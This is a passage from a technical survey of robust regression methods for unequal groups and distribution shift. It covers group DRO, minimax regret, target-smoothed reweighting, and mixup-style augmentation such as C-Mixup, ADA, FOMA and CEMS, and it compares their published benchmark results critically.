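The regrets are $c^2$ and $(c-1)^2$, which are equal at $c = 0.5$. The third aim, the maximin approach of Meinshausen and Bühlmann, uses the explained variances, which are $-c^2$ in A and $2c - c^2$ in B. Any nonzero $c$ makes at least one of them negative, so $c = 0$ is best.

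Minimizing the worst-group MSE is the right aim when large errors are harmful whatever their cause. If a drug is dangerous when the predicted dose is far off, patients in a group with noisy outcomes need the smallest error they can get, even if predictions for other groups become somewhat less accurate. Minimizing the worst-group MSE is also reasonable when the groups are about equally noisy.

Regret is the better choice when noise levels differ between groups and the model should come as close as possible to the true relation in each one. *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (Agarwal and Zhang, 2022) gives an example with two candidate predictions, 0.3 and 0.6. In one group the target is always 0.1, and in the other it is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Minimizing the worst MSE selects 0.6, because the noisy second group has the larger error for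 both candidates, and 0.6 does slightly better there. Minimax regret would instead select 0.3, whose worst regret is 0.03, compared with 0.21 for 0.6.

*Taking a Moment for Distributional Robustness* (2024) points out that, with squared error, minimizing the worst regret is equivalent to minimizing the worst-case distance between the model and the true regression function, apart from any distance that no model in the chosen class can remove. A bound on every group's regret also holds for every mixture of the groups, because no single model can do better on a mixture than separate models for each group.

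Minimizing worst-case regret also protects against changes in group proportions. *Minimax Regret Learning for Data with Heterogeneous Subgroups* (2024) simulated groups with different regression coefficients, drawn from two ranges. As more of the data came from one range, the worst-case regret of the pooled fit rose substantially, while the three other methods compared were less sensitive to the change.

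But regret can also make a poor choice, as another example from Agarwal and Zhang shows. Three models have these losses:

| Model | Loss in group 1 | Loss in group 2 | Worst loss | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 3 | Just over 0.5 | 0.4 | Just over 0.5 | Just over 0.5 |

Minimizing regret selects model 2, although model 3 is almost as good in group 1 and far better in group 2. This happens because model 1's perfect score in group 1 raises the regret of both other models there. Agarwal and Zhang note that such large differences between the groups' best models might be due to overfitting.

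Training for regret requires only a small change to group DRO. The developer first trains a model on each group alone and records its loss as $k_g$, then uses $L_g - k_g$ instead of $L_g$ in step 3. The gradient step stays the same because $k_g$ is a constant. Estimating $k_g$ is hard for small groups. A linear model with $d$ coefficients, fitted to $n_g$ examples with noise variance $\sigma^2$, has an average training MSE of $\sigma^2(1 - d/n_g)$. With 10 coefficients, 50 examples and a noise variance of 4, the average training MSE is 3.2, so even the true regression function would appear to have a regret of 0.8. Computing $k_g$ on held-out data avoids this bias, but a small group's own model may still be far from the best achievable model.

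Agarwal and Zhang also prove that, with squared error and a convex set of candidate models, the extra worst-case regret from limited data shrinks in proportion to $B/n$. Here $n$ is the number of training examples, and $B$ is an upper limit on how many times more common any example can be in a test distribution than in training. If the test distributions are the groups, $B$ is at most 1 divided by the smallest group's share of the data, or 20 for a group that makes up 5%. The $B/n$ rate is an advantage over group DRO, whose worst-case loss can't in general approach its optimum faster than $1/\sqrt{n}$.

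Maximizing the minimum explained variance suits cases where a sensible default exists and the model must not do worse than it in any group. If an agency currently assumes the same wealth everywhere, it could define zero as that level and use a model only where the model improves on the assumption. The result depends heavily on this baseline. If the targets in the example were measured from 1 instead of 0, the method would choose B's mean, $c = 1$ on the original scale. The method also limits the model's reliance on inputs whose effect changes sign between groups, and it can remove them entirely, as it did with the second input in Meinshausen and Bühlmann's example.

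*Distributionally Robust Learning for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2023) uses several labeled datasets and unlabeled inputs from the place where the model will be used. It takes the new inputs as given and protects only against changes in how the target depends on them. If developers express what they know about the future mix of groups as general convex constraints, minimizing regret becomes NP-hard in this setting, meaning that no efficient algorithm is known. But an objective based on explained variance remains efficient to compute and still accounts for unequal noise.

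### Sharing information between similar groups

Group DRO treats groups as unrelated, but when regression groups are defined by an attribute and a target bin, groups in adjacent bins are often similar. Suppose the training set for one ethnic group has 12 faces aged 70, one aged 71 and 12 aged 72. Inverse-frequency weighting would give the 71-year-old face 12 times the weight of each face aged 70 or 72, although the model can learn almost as much about age 71 from those faces.

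Xu and colleagues reduce such jumps with label distribution smoothing (LDS), an existing method that averages the counts of neighboring target bins. They apply it separately within each attribute value $a$ to get a smoothed density $\hat p_a(y)$, and give example $i$ the weight $1/\hat p_{a_i}(y_i)^\alpha$. A second weight shares counts between similar attributes, such as countries with similar levels of wealth. If $n_{(b,a)}$ is the number of training examples in target bin $b$ with attribute $a$, the smoothed count and final weight are

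$$\tilde n_{(b,a)} = \sum_{a'} K_{aa'}\, n_{(b,a')}, \qquad w_i = \frac{1}{\hat p_{a_i}(y_i)^{\alpha}} \cdot \frac{1}{\tilde n_{(b_i,a_i)}^{\alpha}}.$$

Training then minimizes the weighted absolute error. The similarity matrix $K$ comes from three steps:

1. Measure the distance between every pair of attributes.
2. Place the attributes as points $z_a$ in a plane so that their distances match the measured ones as closely as possible. This is multidimensional scaling, the "MDS" in the names of the two methods.
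3. Set $K_{aa'}$ proportional to $\exp(-\|z_a - z_{a'}\|^2 / 2\tau^2)$, where $\tau$ is the median distance between points, and scale each row to add up to 1.

The two methods differ only in the first step. L-MDS measures the Wasserstein distance between the attributes' target distributions, which is the average distance that values must move to turn one distribution into the other. This requires only the training targets, so developers can compute the distances once before training. F-MDS compares the average image features of each attribute, as the network currently represents them, and updates the distances during training.

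If a bin contains rich villages in three countries whose points lie on a line at positions 0, 1 and 3, then $\tau$ is 2 and the first row of $K$ is 0.45, 0.40 and 0.15.

| Country | Villages in the bin | Smoothed count | Square-root weight, original count | Square-root weight, smoothed count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 30 | 0.71 | 0.18 |
| B | 40 | 39 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| C | 90 | 60 | 0.11 | 0.13 |

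Smoothing reduces the ratio between the largest and smallest weights from 6.7 to 1.4, which makes training much less dependent on A's two villages. With many attributes, the smoothing is even stronger. If 20 countries were all at the median distance from one another, a country's own count would make up only 8% of its smoothed count, so the second weight would depend almost entirely on how common a level of wealth is across all countries.

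The formula multiplies two weights, so $\alpha = 1/2$ can correct for scarcity about as strongly as ordinary inverse-frequency weighting when the attributes have similar target distributions. Neither method can weight a combination with no training examples, so any improvement on that combination has to come from examples at neighboring ages or in similar groups.

### Results on regression tasks

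In the first test of group DRO on PovertyMap, published by Koh and colleagues in 2021, its worst-group correlation was 0.39, compared with 0.45 for ERM. The training groups were countries, but the evaluation groups were urban and rural villages in other countries. Group DRO also gives more weight to countries with higher squared error, while the benchmark scores correlation. A country can have a high squared error simply because wealth varies widely there, which tends to raise the correlation.

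Xu and colleagues trained and tested on the same countries, ethnic groups, webcams or programming languages, and minimized the absolute error that they also report. For the three image datasets they trained a standard network, ResNet-18. For CodeNet they used a pretrained language model and trained only the part that produces the prediction. Each cell gives the group-averaged MAE followed by the worst group's MAE, both averaged over five random seeds.

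| Method | PovertyMap, countries | UTKFace, ethnic groups (years) | SkyFinder, webcams (°C) | CodeNet, languages (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.502 / 0.679 | 7.26 / 9.19 | 3.41 / 5.95 | 269.0 / 350.3 |
| Resampling | 0.503 / 0.710 | 7.50 / 9.40 | 3.35 / 5.76 | – |
| Inverse-frequency weighting | 0.520 / 0.750 | 8.25 / 9.62 | 3.91 / 7.13 | 253.5 / 306.3 |
| Square-root weighting | 0.509 / 0.670 | 7.18 / 9.02 | 3.26 / 5.85 | 248.3 / 299.4 |
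| Class-balanced loss | 0.513 / 0.720 | 8.19 / 9.61 | 3.90 / 7.24 | 251.8 / 301.3 |
| LDS | 0.499 / 0.712 | 7.09 / 8.90 | 3.56 / 6.44 | 263.3 / 322.4 |
| DANN | 0.685 / 0.869 | 7.82 / 9.69 | 3.76 / 6.75 | 276.4 / 348.8 |
| Rank-N-Contrast | 0.490 / 0.675 | 7.25 / 9.22 | 3.24 / 5.69 | – |
| Group DRO | 0.489 / 0.648 | 7.29 / 9.02 | 3.35 / 6.00 | – |
| L-MDS | 0.484 / 0.666 | 7.17 / 8.94 | 3.27 / 5.81 | 243.1 / 299.0 |
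| F-MDS | 0.485 / 0.670 | 7.08 / 8.71 | 3.29 / 5.81 | 250.4 / 287.2 |
| L-MDS with F-MDS | 0.490 / 0.642 | 7.29 / 9.04 | 3.30 / 5.78 | 249.2 / 299.5 |

Class-balanced loss is a variant of inverse-frequency weighting in which each additional example in a large group counts for less. Rank-N-Contrast first trains the network to order its features by target value, then fits a linear model to those features.

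With matching groups, group DRO had the second-lowest error in the worst country of PovertyMap, 0.648, compared with 0.642 for L-MDS with F-MDS. But it did no better than square-root weighting on UTKFace and slightly worse than ERM on SkyFinder. A network can easily memorize the few images from SkyFinder's rarest webcams, so their training loss may be too low for group DRO to give them more weight.

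No method had the lowest worst-group error on every dataset. F-MDS did best on UTKFace and CodeNet, and Rank-N-Contrast did best on SkyFinder. Inverse-frequency weighting increased the worst group's error on all three image datasets, including by 10% on PovertyMap and 20% on SkyFinder, but reduced it by 13% on CodeNet. Many of the smaller differences on the image datasets could be due to chance, for the reasons given earlier.

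CodeNet has the largest gains, but they have little to do with programming languages, which are equally common in training. Weighting by language alone would therefore change nothing. Only the run times are unbalanced, so any method that gives more weight to rare run times should help. Square-root weighting achieved about 80% of F-MDS's improvement.

Square-root weighting reduced the worst group's error on all four datasets. The only other methods to do so were L-MDS, F-MDS and their combination. Xu and colleagues' overall ranking, which averages each method's ranks across many scores, does not include square-root weighting. Its average rank on the four datasets is 4.63, which would put it third, behind L-MDS (3.55) and F-MDS (3.68) and just ahead of Rank-N-Contrast (4.70). It is therefore a sensible first method to try, especially as it takes one line of code.

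The advantage of L-MDS also depends on its settings. The paper gives a smoothing window of five bins and a width of 2 for both methods, but the image results in the main tables match those for a window of nine bins. With the stated settings, L-MDS had a worst-country error of 0.694 on PovertyMap, compared with 0.679 for ERM and 0.655 for F-MDS. Most other L-MDS settings and all F-MDS settings did better than ERM. Replacing the Gaussian smoothing window with a Laplacian one lowered the worst-country error of L-MDS from 0.666 to 0.624, a larger change than the gap between ERM and the best method in the table.

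The methods seem to help more when data are scarce. On UTKFace, F-MDS reduced the worst ethnic group's error from 9.19 to 8.71 years with all the training data, and from 10.33 to 9.49 years with half of it. With a fifth of the data, L-MDS reduced the error from 12.14 to 11.19 years.

Improving predictions for the worst country increased error for well-represented villages. For combinations of country and wealth with more than 100 training images, the average MAE on PovertyMap was 0.256 with ERM, 0.271 with L-MDS alone, 0.352 with L-MDS and F-MDS combined, 0.376 with group DRO and 0.485 with inverse-frequency weighting. An agency that mostly needs predictions for common kinds of villages might therefore prefer L-MDS alone or even ERM.

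### Solving the linear case directly

For linear regression, finding the model with the lowest worst-group MSE is a convex problem. One way to solve it is to minimize a number $t$ subject to $L_g \le t$ for every group, which general-purpose software can do for problems of moderate size. The regret and explained-variance versions can be solved the same way, with the constraint $L_g - k_g \le t$ instead.

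*Distributionally Robust Linear Regression With Block Lewis Weights* (Manoj and Patel, 2026) presents a faster method for problems with many groups. Block Lewis weights are importance weights for the groups' data, chosen so that a single weighted least-squares problem approximates the worst-group problem. The algorithm replaces the maximum over groups with a smooth approximation and improves the solution in a series of steps, using the weights to limit how far each step may go in each direction.

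The result has a worst-group RMSE at most $1+\varepsilon$ times the lowest possible. Apart from logarithmic factors, the number of linear systems the algorithm must solve is at most proportional to

$$\frac{\min\{\operatorname{rank}(A),\, m\}^{1/3}}{\varepsilon^{2/3}},$$

where $m$ is the number of groups and $A$ contains the inputs of all examples. The rank of $A$ is at most the number of input features, so with 10 features, going from 100 groups to 10,000 barely changes this limit. The corresponding limit for a standard interior-point method grows with $\sqrt{m}$, so it would rise tenfold. But that method needs few extra steps for very high accuracy, which makes it preferable when $\varepsilon$ has to be tiny.

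A related algorithm balances average and worst-group performance by minimizing the average of $L_g^{p/2}$ over the groups. Developers choose the compromise by setting $p$, where $p = 2$ gives the ordinary group average and larger values put more emphasis on the worst groups. In the constant-prediction example, the best $c$ is 0.5 for $p = 2$ and about 0.73 for $p = 4$, and it approaches 1 as $p$ grows. Unequal noise still affects the result for any $p$ above 2.

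Manoj and Patel tested a simplified version of their solver on US census data, predicting the logarithm of personal income from 10 features such as age, education and hours worked. The groups were the 50 states and Puerto Rico, with 200 people from each. Every method started from the least-squares solution, and the table shows what each needed to get within 1% of the lowest possible worst-group loss.

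| Method | Iterations | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Subgradient descent | Target not reached | – |
| Gradient descent with momentum, smoothed maximum | 47 | 0.062 |
| Interior-point method | 8 | 0.066 |
| New solver without Lewis weights | 1 | 0.019 |
| New solver with Lewis weights | 1 | 0.019 |

The new solver was about three times as fast as the alternatives, but the Lewis weights made no visible difference, and all the times were too short to matter in practice. On a harder artificial problem with 100 groups, five of them very different from the rest, the weights helped only slightly, and the interior-point method reached the lowest final loss. The experiments therefore support the general approach more than the weights. In theory, the weights should help most when there are far more groups than features.

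The least-squares model had an average loss of 108.2 and a worst group loss of 138.1, in California. Minimizing the worst group loss brought every group's loss to between about 107 and 114. California's loss fell by 18%, while the average rose by roughly 3%. These losses are on the training data, so they do not measure how well the models would predict other people's incomes.

Losses of this size also suggest that the model had no intercept. With standardized features and no intercept, its predictions would center on zero. Predicting zero for an income of $33,000, which has a natural logarithm of 10.4, gives a squared error of 108, about the average loss. Predicting the mean log income would give a far lower loss. California's high loss may then reflect its high incomes more than any difference in how age, education or working hours relate to income there.

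## Training on mixed or synthetic examples

Reweighting gives rare examples more influence, but the model still trains only on collected examples. Data augmentation adds artificial ones. In many image tasks, developers can shift or mirror a photograph and keep its target. These changes do not apply to a table of crime statistics, and rotating an image changes the target if the target is an angle. Mixup and four later methods, C-Mixup, Anchor Data Augmentation (ADA), FOMA and CEMS, therefore compute a new target along with each new input. They need no group labels, and any improvement in worst-group performance is a side effect.

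### Mixup and wrong targets

Mixup picks two training examples at random and blends them:

$$\tilde x = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)x_j, \qquad \tilde y = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda)y_j.$$

The weight $\lambda$ comes from a Beta$(\alpha, \alpha)$ distribution, which is symmetric around 0.5. With a small $\alpha$, most blends are close to one of the two originals.

In classification, a blend of a cat and a dog can be labeled "70% cat, 30% dog", but a blended regression target is a single number that is generally correct only if the target changes linearly between the two inputs. If $y = x^2$, blending two examples with weights $\lambda$ and $1-\lambda$ gives a target that is too high by $\lambda(1-\lambda)(x_i - x_j)^2$. Halfway between inputs of 0 and 2, the blended target is 2 instead of 1. Halfway between 0 and 0.2, the error is only 0.01.

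A blend of two images with distant targets may have no correct target. A chair facing 0° laid over a chair facing 90° does not look like a chair facing 45°. Yao and colleagues found that mixup could be harmful even without a distribution shift. It raised the RMSE from 2.90 to 3.73 when predicting the noise of aircraft wing sections.

### C-Mixup: partners with similar targets

C-Mixup keeps the blending formula but changes how partners are chosen. For example $i$, the probability of drawing example $j$ is

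$$P(j \mid i) \propto \exp\!\left(-\frac{(y_i - y_j)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

Suppose $y_i = 0$ and $\sigma = 0.5$, and the only candidates have targets of 0.1 and 1. Their weights are $e^{-0.02} = 0.98$ and $e^{-2} = 0.14$, so C-Mixup draws them with probabilities of about 0.88 and 0.12.

Developers have to tune the bandwidth $\sigma$ and the Beta parameter $\alpha$. They also have to choose how to blend examples, using ordinary mixup, Manifold Mixup or, for images, CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one image into another. A very large $\sigma$ turns C-Mixup into ordinary mixup. If $\sigma$ is very small, each example is most likely to be paired with itself, which leaves it unchanged, as in ERM. Yao and colleagues suggest trying values of $\sigma$ from 0.01 to 100, increasing by a factor of ten each time.

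The C-Mixup paper uses surprising bandwidths on two datasets. For Communities and Crime, the targets lie between 0 and 1 and $\sigma$ is 1, so a partner with an identical crime rate is at most 1.65 times as likely to be chosen as any other, which is close to ordinary mixup. For SkillCraft, $\sigma$ is 0.0005, while the model's typical error is above 5 milliseconds. Unless the code rescales the targets or many players have exactly the same latency, C-Mixup is close to ERM on this dataset. Large differences from mixup on Communities and Crime, or from ERM on SkillCraft, are therefore hard to attribute to the choice of partners.

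Examples with similar targets can also have dissimilar inputs. With $y = x^2$, the inputs −1 and 1 have the same target, so C-Mixup readily blends them into an input of 0 with a target of 1, although the correct target is 0. Schneider and colleagues object that the method is valid only if the target changes monotonically with the input. The theorem Yao and colleagues prove for data without a shift does assume this.

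Measuring similarity by the inputs instead would avoid that problem, but distances between images or long feature lists are slow to compute and often uninformative. On the drug-target data, Yao and colleagues got an average correlation of 0.465 with random partners, 0.478 when they chose partners by input distance, 0.483 by distance between the network's internal features, and 0.498 by target. Choosing by target still helped when they added noise to the training targets with a standard deviation 30% as large as the targets' own. The correlation was then 0.356 with C-Mixup, 0.334 with ERM and 0.307 with mixup.

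### When blending cancels domain features

Suppose wealth depends on road density, while soil color has nothing to do with wealth but differs between two countries, coded as +1 in one and −1 in the other. Two equally wealthy villages, one from each country, have the same road density. Blending them keeps that density but gives a soil value of $2\lambda - 1$, which is zero for an equal blend. The average squared soil value falls from 1 to $1/(2\alpha+1)$, which is 1/5 when $\alpha = 2$. Ordinary mixup also weakens the soil signal, but it weakens the road density signal too, because it blends villages with different road densities.

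C-Mixup does not use domain labels, so chance determines whether a village's partner comes from the other country. If both countries have equally many villages at each level of wealth, about half of the partners come from the same country, and mixing those pairs cancels nothing. If nearly all rich villages are in one country, cancellation is rare among rich villages.

The robustness theorem of Yao and colleagues covers an idealized version of this case. It assumes:

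- covariate shift
- a linear relation in which some inputs have no effect on the target
- two training domains made of pairs, where the members of each pair have nearly identical relevant inputs and opposite irrelevant ones
- very little noise, and a bandwidth so small that C-Mixup nearly always selects the other member of the pair

Under the theorem's conditions, which include a large enough sample, ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large coefficients) will, with high probability, have a lower MSE with C-Mixup than with random partners or partners chosen by input. The theorem does not compare C-Mixup with ERM, and it covers overall error, not error in the worst domain.

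The assumption of opposite features matters because blending can strengthen a shortcut that usually works. In RCF-MNIST, 80% of the training images follow the color rule. If C-Mixup blends pairs of same-angle images in equal parts, 64% of the blends combine two images that follow the rule, 4% combine two that reverse it, and 32% combine one of each, which produces purple at every angle. The correlation between color and angle then rises from 0.60 to 0.73, because blending averages out many of the exceptions that show color is unreliable. C-Mixup still had a lower error than ERM on this dataset (0.146 versus 0.162), so the gain probably comes from something other than cancellation.

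### ADA: moving examples toward or away from a cluster center

ADA adapts anchor regression, a method from causal inference that protects a linear model against shifts of limited size. Schneider and colleagues first group similar training examples with k-means clustering. In each small batch of training data, they compute the mean input $\bar x$ and mean target $\bar y$ of every cluster and draw one number $\gamma$ for the whole batch. For clusters, their formula reduces to

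$$\tilde x = \bar x + \frac{x - \bar x}{\sqrt\gamma}, \qquad \tilde y = \bar y + \frac{y - \bar y}{\sqrt\gamma}.$$

If an example has a target of 3 and its cluster's mean is 2, $\gamma = 4$ moves the target to 2.5 and $\gamma = 1/4$ moves it to 4. The input moves by the same proportion. Unlike mixup's blends, the new example can therefore lie outside the range of the originals, which might help with test domains beyond the training data.

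The number $\gamma$ is drawn uniformly between $1/c$ and $c$. Developers tune the number of clusters and $c$, and choose whether to move the inputs or the network's internal features. The new targets are accurate only if the relation between inputs and targets is nearly linear within each cluster, so wide clusters require a small $c$. In a test on a cosine curve with 20 training points and two clusters, the MSE varied from 0.083 to 0.470 when only the range of $\gamma$ changed. Without augmentation, it was 0.097.

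ADA's effect also depends on batch size. An example that is alone in its cluster within a batch is its own mean, so ADA leaves it unchanged. For the drug-target data, Schneider and colleagues used 24 clusters and batches of 32. If the clusters are equally large, this happens to about a quarter of the examples.

### FOMA: shrinking minor patterns in a batch

Kaufman and Azencot (2024), in *First-Order Manifold Data Augmentation for Regression Learning*, start from the assumption that real data lie close to a surface with far fewer dimensions than the data have columns. Their method, FOMA, moves examples toward a flat approximation of that surface:

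1. Form a batch of examples with similar targets, and write each example's inputs and target as one row of a matrix $A$.
2. Compute the singular value decomposition $A = USV^\top$, which splits the matrix into patterns ordered by size. The singular values on the diagonal of $S$ are the sizes.
3. Keep the $k$ largest singular values, and multiply the others by a number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, drawn from a Beta distribution.
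4. Multiply the three matrices again, and separate the result into new inputs and new targets.

Suppose each example in a batch has one input, and the batch's main pattern is that input and target are equal. An example with input 1.2 and target 0.8 consists of the main pattern (1, 1) plus a deviation of (0.2, −0.2). Setting $\lambda = 0.5$ halves the deviation, so the new example has input 1.1 and target 0.9.

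The developer can set $k$ to an estimate of the surface's dimension or, in a variant called FOMA$_\rho$, choose it so that the retained singular values make up at most a share $\rho$ of the sum of all singular values. The developer also chooses the Beta parameter, the layer at which to apply the method, and whether to shrink the small or the large singular values. Kaufman and Azencot shrank the large ones in their reported FOMA$_\rho$ runs on the crime and drug-target data. This is inconsistent with moving examples toward the surface, so the geometry cannot explain those results.

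On PovertyMap, selecting batches with similar targets raised FOMA's worst-group correlation to 0.49, from 0.43 with random batches. But shrinking small patterns could hurt small groups. If a few rural villages in a batch deviate from the pattern of the urban majority, FOMA may shrink that deviation as if it were noise.

### CEMS: following the curve

A flat approximation is poor where the data curve. Kaufman and Azencot (2025), in *Curvature Enhanced Data Augmentation for Regression*, replace it with a quadratic one. Their method, CEMS, again joins each example's inputs and target, then finds a neighborhood of similar examples. A singular value decomposition separates the directions along the data surface from those perpendicular to it. Least squares then fits the perpendicular position as a quadratic function of the position along the surface. Finally, CEMS takes a small random step along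 the surface, computes the perpendicular position from the fitted function, and converts the result back into inputs and a target.

The curve $y = x^2$ is horizontal at its lowest point, so a step of 0.3 along a linear approximation there gives the example (0.3, 0), whose target is 0.09 too low. A quadratic approximation gives the exact point, (0.3, 0.09). In general, the error of a linear approximation grows with the square of the step size, and the error of a quadratic approximation grows with the cube.

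The main setting to tune is the size of the random step. Batch size also matters, because the batch serves as the neighborhood. If the surface has 10 dimensions, the quadratic function has 65 unknown coefficients for each perpendicular direction. A batch of 32 examples cannot determine them without a further constraint, such as a ridge penalty, so the curvature estimate may be poor.

The extra computation is moderate. In a timing test with equal settings, training on RCF-MNIST took 172 seconds with ERM, 364 with FOMA, 445 with CEMS, 465 with ADA and 1,700 with C-Mixup. On the drug-target data, ADA was slowest at 3,519 seconds, compared with 653 for ERM and 1,317 for CEMS.

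### Results on the shared datasets

All four methods have results on most of the five datasets that Yao and colleagues used. The "Run in" column gives the paper whose experiments produced each row. Where two figures appear together, the first is the average and the second is the result for the worst domain.

| Method | Run in | RCF-MNIST, RMSE | Crime, RMSE | SkillCraft, RMSE | Drug-target, r | PovertyMap, r |
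|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | C-Mixup paper | 0.162 | 0.134 / 0.173 | 5.89 / 10.18 | 0.464 / 0.429 | 0.80 / 0.50 |
| Mixup | C-Mixup paper | 0.176 | 0.128 / 0.154 | 5.76 / 9.21 | 0.465 / 0.437 | 0.81 / 0.46 |
| C-Mixup | C-Mixup paper | 0.146 | 0.123 / 0.146 | 5.20 / 7.36 | 0.498 / 0.458 | 0.81 / 0.53 |
| ERM | ADA paper | 0.164 | 0.136 / 0.170 | 6.15 / 7.91 | 0.483 / 0.439 | – |
| Mixup | ADA paper | 0.159 | 0.134 / 0.168 | 6.46 / 9.83 | 0.459 / 0.424 | – |
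| Manifold Mixup | ADA paper | 0.157 | 0.128 / 0.155 | 5.91 / 9.26 | 0.474 / 0.431 | – |
| C-Mixup | ADA paper | 0.158 | 0.132 / 0.165 | 6.22 / 8.22 | 0.474 / 0.435 | 0.80 / 0.54 |
| ADA | ADA paper | 0.175 | 0.130 / 0.156 | 5.30 / 6.88 | 0.493 / 0.448 | 0.79 / 0.52 |
| C-Mixup | FOMA paper | 0.153 | 0.131 / 0.166 | – | 0.474 / 0.441 | 0.80 / 0.52 |
| FOMA | FOMA paper | 0.171 | 0.132 / 0.164 | – | 0.496 / 0.430 | 0.78 / 0.49 |
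| FOMA$_\rho$ | FOMA paper | 0.159 | 0.128 / 0.158 | – | 0.503 / 0.459 | 0.83 / 0.48 |
| CEMS | CEMS paper | 0.146 | 0.128 / 0.159 | 5.14 / 6.32 | 0.511 / 0.465 | 0.81 / 0.50 |

A method sometimes improves average and worst-domain performance by very different amounts. On SkillCraft, Kaufman and Azencot report that CEMS improves average performance by 1% over the next best method, C-Mixup, and worst-league performance by 8% over the next best, ADA.

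Average and worst-group performance can also move in opposite directions. On PovertyMap, FOMA$_\rho$ has the highest average correlation in the table, 0.83, but its worst-group correlation of 0.48 is below ERM's 0.50. On the drug-target data, plain FOMA beats the ERM results from the ADA paper on average (0.496 versus 0.483) but not in the worse year (0.430 versus 0.439). Kaufman and Azencot describe a noticeable gap between FOMA and methods such as C-Mixup and ADA on these two datasets, but in their results FOMA$_\rho$ matches or beats both methods on the drug-target data, on average and in the worse year.

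The ADA paper reports inconsistent RMSEs for ADA on RCF-MNIST. The main table gives 0.175, which is worse than ERM, while the detailed table gives 0.163. If 0.175 is correct, it contradicts Schneider and colleagues' claim that they found no case in which ADA was harmful.

### Copied baselines, reruns and network size

The papers appear to use the same test sets. Yao and colleagues and Schneider and colleagues report the same numbers of examples and domains in each part of Communities and Crime and SkillCraft, although neither paper names the test states or leagues. Both average results over three random seeds, except that Yao and colleagues use the five folds for PovertyMap.

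The baselines are less comparable. Schneider and colleagues reran ERM, mixup and C-Mixup with the published code and settings, but could not fully reproduce the C-Mixup results. In the FOMA paper, Kaufman and Azencot reran C-Mixup and most of the ADA experiments but copied the results for ERM and mixup. In the CEMS paper, they copied every baseline, taking ERM's SkillCraft scores from the ADA paper and C-Mixup's from Yao and colleagues.

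The CEMS paper's table combines results from different sources, which changes the apparent benefit of C-Mixup. The table implies that C-Mixup has a 7% lower error than ERM in the worst SkillCraft league, but nobody measured that reduction in a single set of experiments. Yao and colleagues found a 28% lower error, while Schneider and colleagues found a 4% higher error when they reran the comparison.

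The FOMA results copied into the CEMS paper come from two variants. For PovertyMap, the paper reports plain FOMA's average of 0.78, but for the other datasets it uses FOMA$_\rho$. If it had used FOMA$_\rho$'s PovertyMap average of 0.83, CEMS would not tie for the best average.

The papers use the name "mixup" for different methods. Yao and colleagues blended examples the same way for mixup as for C-Mixup, using Manifold Mixup for the crime data and CutMix for PovertyMap. Their worst-state mixup error of 0.154 on the crime data therefore corresponds to the ADA paper's 0.155 for Manifold Mixup, not to its 0.168 for mixup. In the ADA paper's rerun, Manifold Mixup with random partners had a lower error than C-Mixup, at 0.155 versus 0.165. This fits the earlier calculation that C-Mixup's bandwidth for these data hardly favors partners with similar targets.

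Tuning may explain part of ADA's advantage. Schneider and colleagues searched for ADA's best learning rate, batch size and number of training passes, but used the published settings for C-Mixup, mixup and ERM. On SkillCraft, they trained ADA with a learning rate of 0.001 and the other methods with 0.01. Running ERM at the lower rate would show how much of the gain comes from the new examples.

For PovertyMap, Yao and colleagues list ResNet-50, while both later papers by Kaufman and Azencot use the smaller ResNet-18. Network size seems to matter little for C-Mixup, whose worst-group correlation was 0.53 in the original experiments, 0.52 in the rerun for the FOMA paper, and 0.54 in the rerun for the ADA paper. This result has therefore been reproduced more closely than those on the other datasets.

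C-Mixup's improvement over ERM on PovertyMap is less clear, because neither rerun included ERM. Yao and colleagues took most of their PovertyMap baselines from WILDS, but they report a worst-group correlation of 0.50 for ERM, while Koh and colleagues published 0.45. C-Mixup's gain is 0.03 over the first figure and 0.08 over the second.

### Which gains exceed the spread

The next table shows each method's worst-domain improvement over ERM in the same paper, with the standard deviation of ERM's score over three seeds in parentheses. Negative figures mean the method did worse than ERM.

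| Comparison | Crime, RMSE | SkillCraft, RMSE | Drug-target, r |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-Mixup, original | 0.027 (0.009) | 2.82 (1.75) | 0.029 (0.004) |
| C-Mixup, rerun in the ADA paper | 0.005 (0.007) | −0.32 (0.32) | −0.004 (0.015) |
| ADA | 0.014 (0.007) | 1.03 (0.32) | 0.009 (0.015) |

C-Mixup's gains all exceeded the spread in the original results, but none did in the rerun. The original SkillCraft result also depends on an unusually erratic baseline, and V-REx did almost as well as C-Mixup there. In the rerun on PovertyMap, C-Mixup's gain of 0.03 over the copied ERM score is well within the standard deviation of 0.07 over folds.

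ADA's gain in the worst state is larger than either method's standard deviation, but its gain in the worst league is smaller than ADA's standard deviation of 1.27. The average over the SkillCraft leagues is more convincing, because ADA reduces RMSE by 0.85 and the standard deviations are 0.41 for ERM and 0.18 for ADA.

In the worst league, CEMS improves on ADA by 8%, or 0.56, which is less than half of ADA's standard deviation. On the drug-target data, CEMS beats the copied ERM scores by 0.028 on average and 0.026 in the worse year, and both differences exceed ERM's spread. It beats FOMA$_\rho$ by only 0.008 and 0.006, respectively. Its low error on RCF-MNIST depends on how the batches were formed. The RMSE was 0.146 with nearest neighbors, 0.162 with random batches, and 0.173 with neighbors sampled at random but weighted toward closer ones. Kaufman and Azencot had tuned the other settings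 for nearest neighbors, which puts the alternatives at a disadvantage.

FOMA$_\rho$ improves on the copied ERM scores by 0.012 in the worst state and by 0.020 in the worse year of the drug-target data, both somewhat more than ERM's spread. Part of the benefit may come from perturbing the data in any way. When Kaufman and Azencot added random noise to the inputs and targets, the average drug-target correlation rose from 0.483 to 0.492, almost half of FOMA$_\rho$'s improvement, although the worse year gained only 0.003.

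The standard deviation across three seeds does not capture all the uncertainty in a result. C-Mixup's error in the worst state was 0.146 (standard deviation 0.002) in the original experiments and 0.165 (standard deviation 0.005) in the ADA paper's rerun, which used the published code and settings. This difference of 0.019 is larger than ADA's gain over ERM.

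## Training with domain, location and pretrained information

Most grouped datasets record the country, camera or coordinates of each example. Developers can use this information to train the model to ignore features that differ between domains, hoping that the remaining features also predict well in a new domain. Or they can give the model the domain or location as an input, so that it can treat a metal roof as a sign of wealth in one country and of poverty in another.

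### Penalizing differences between domains

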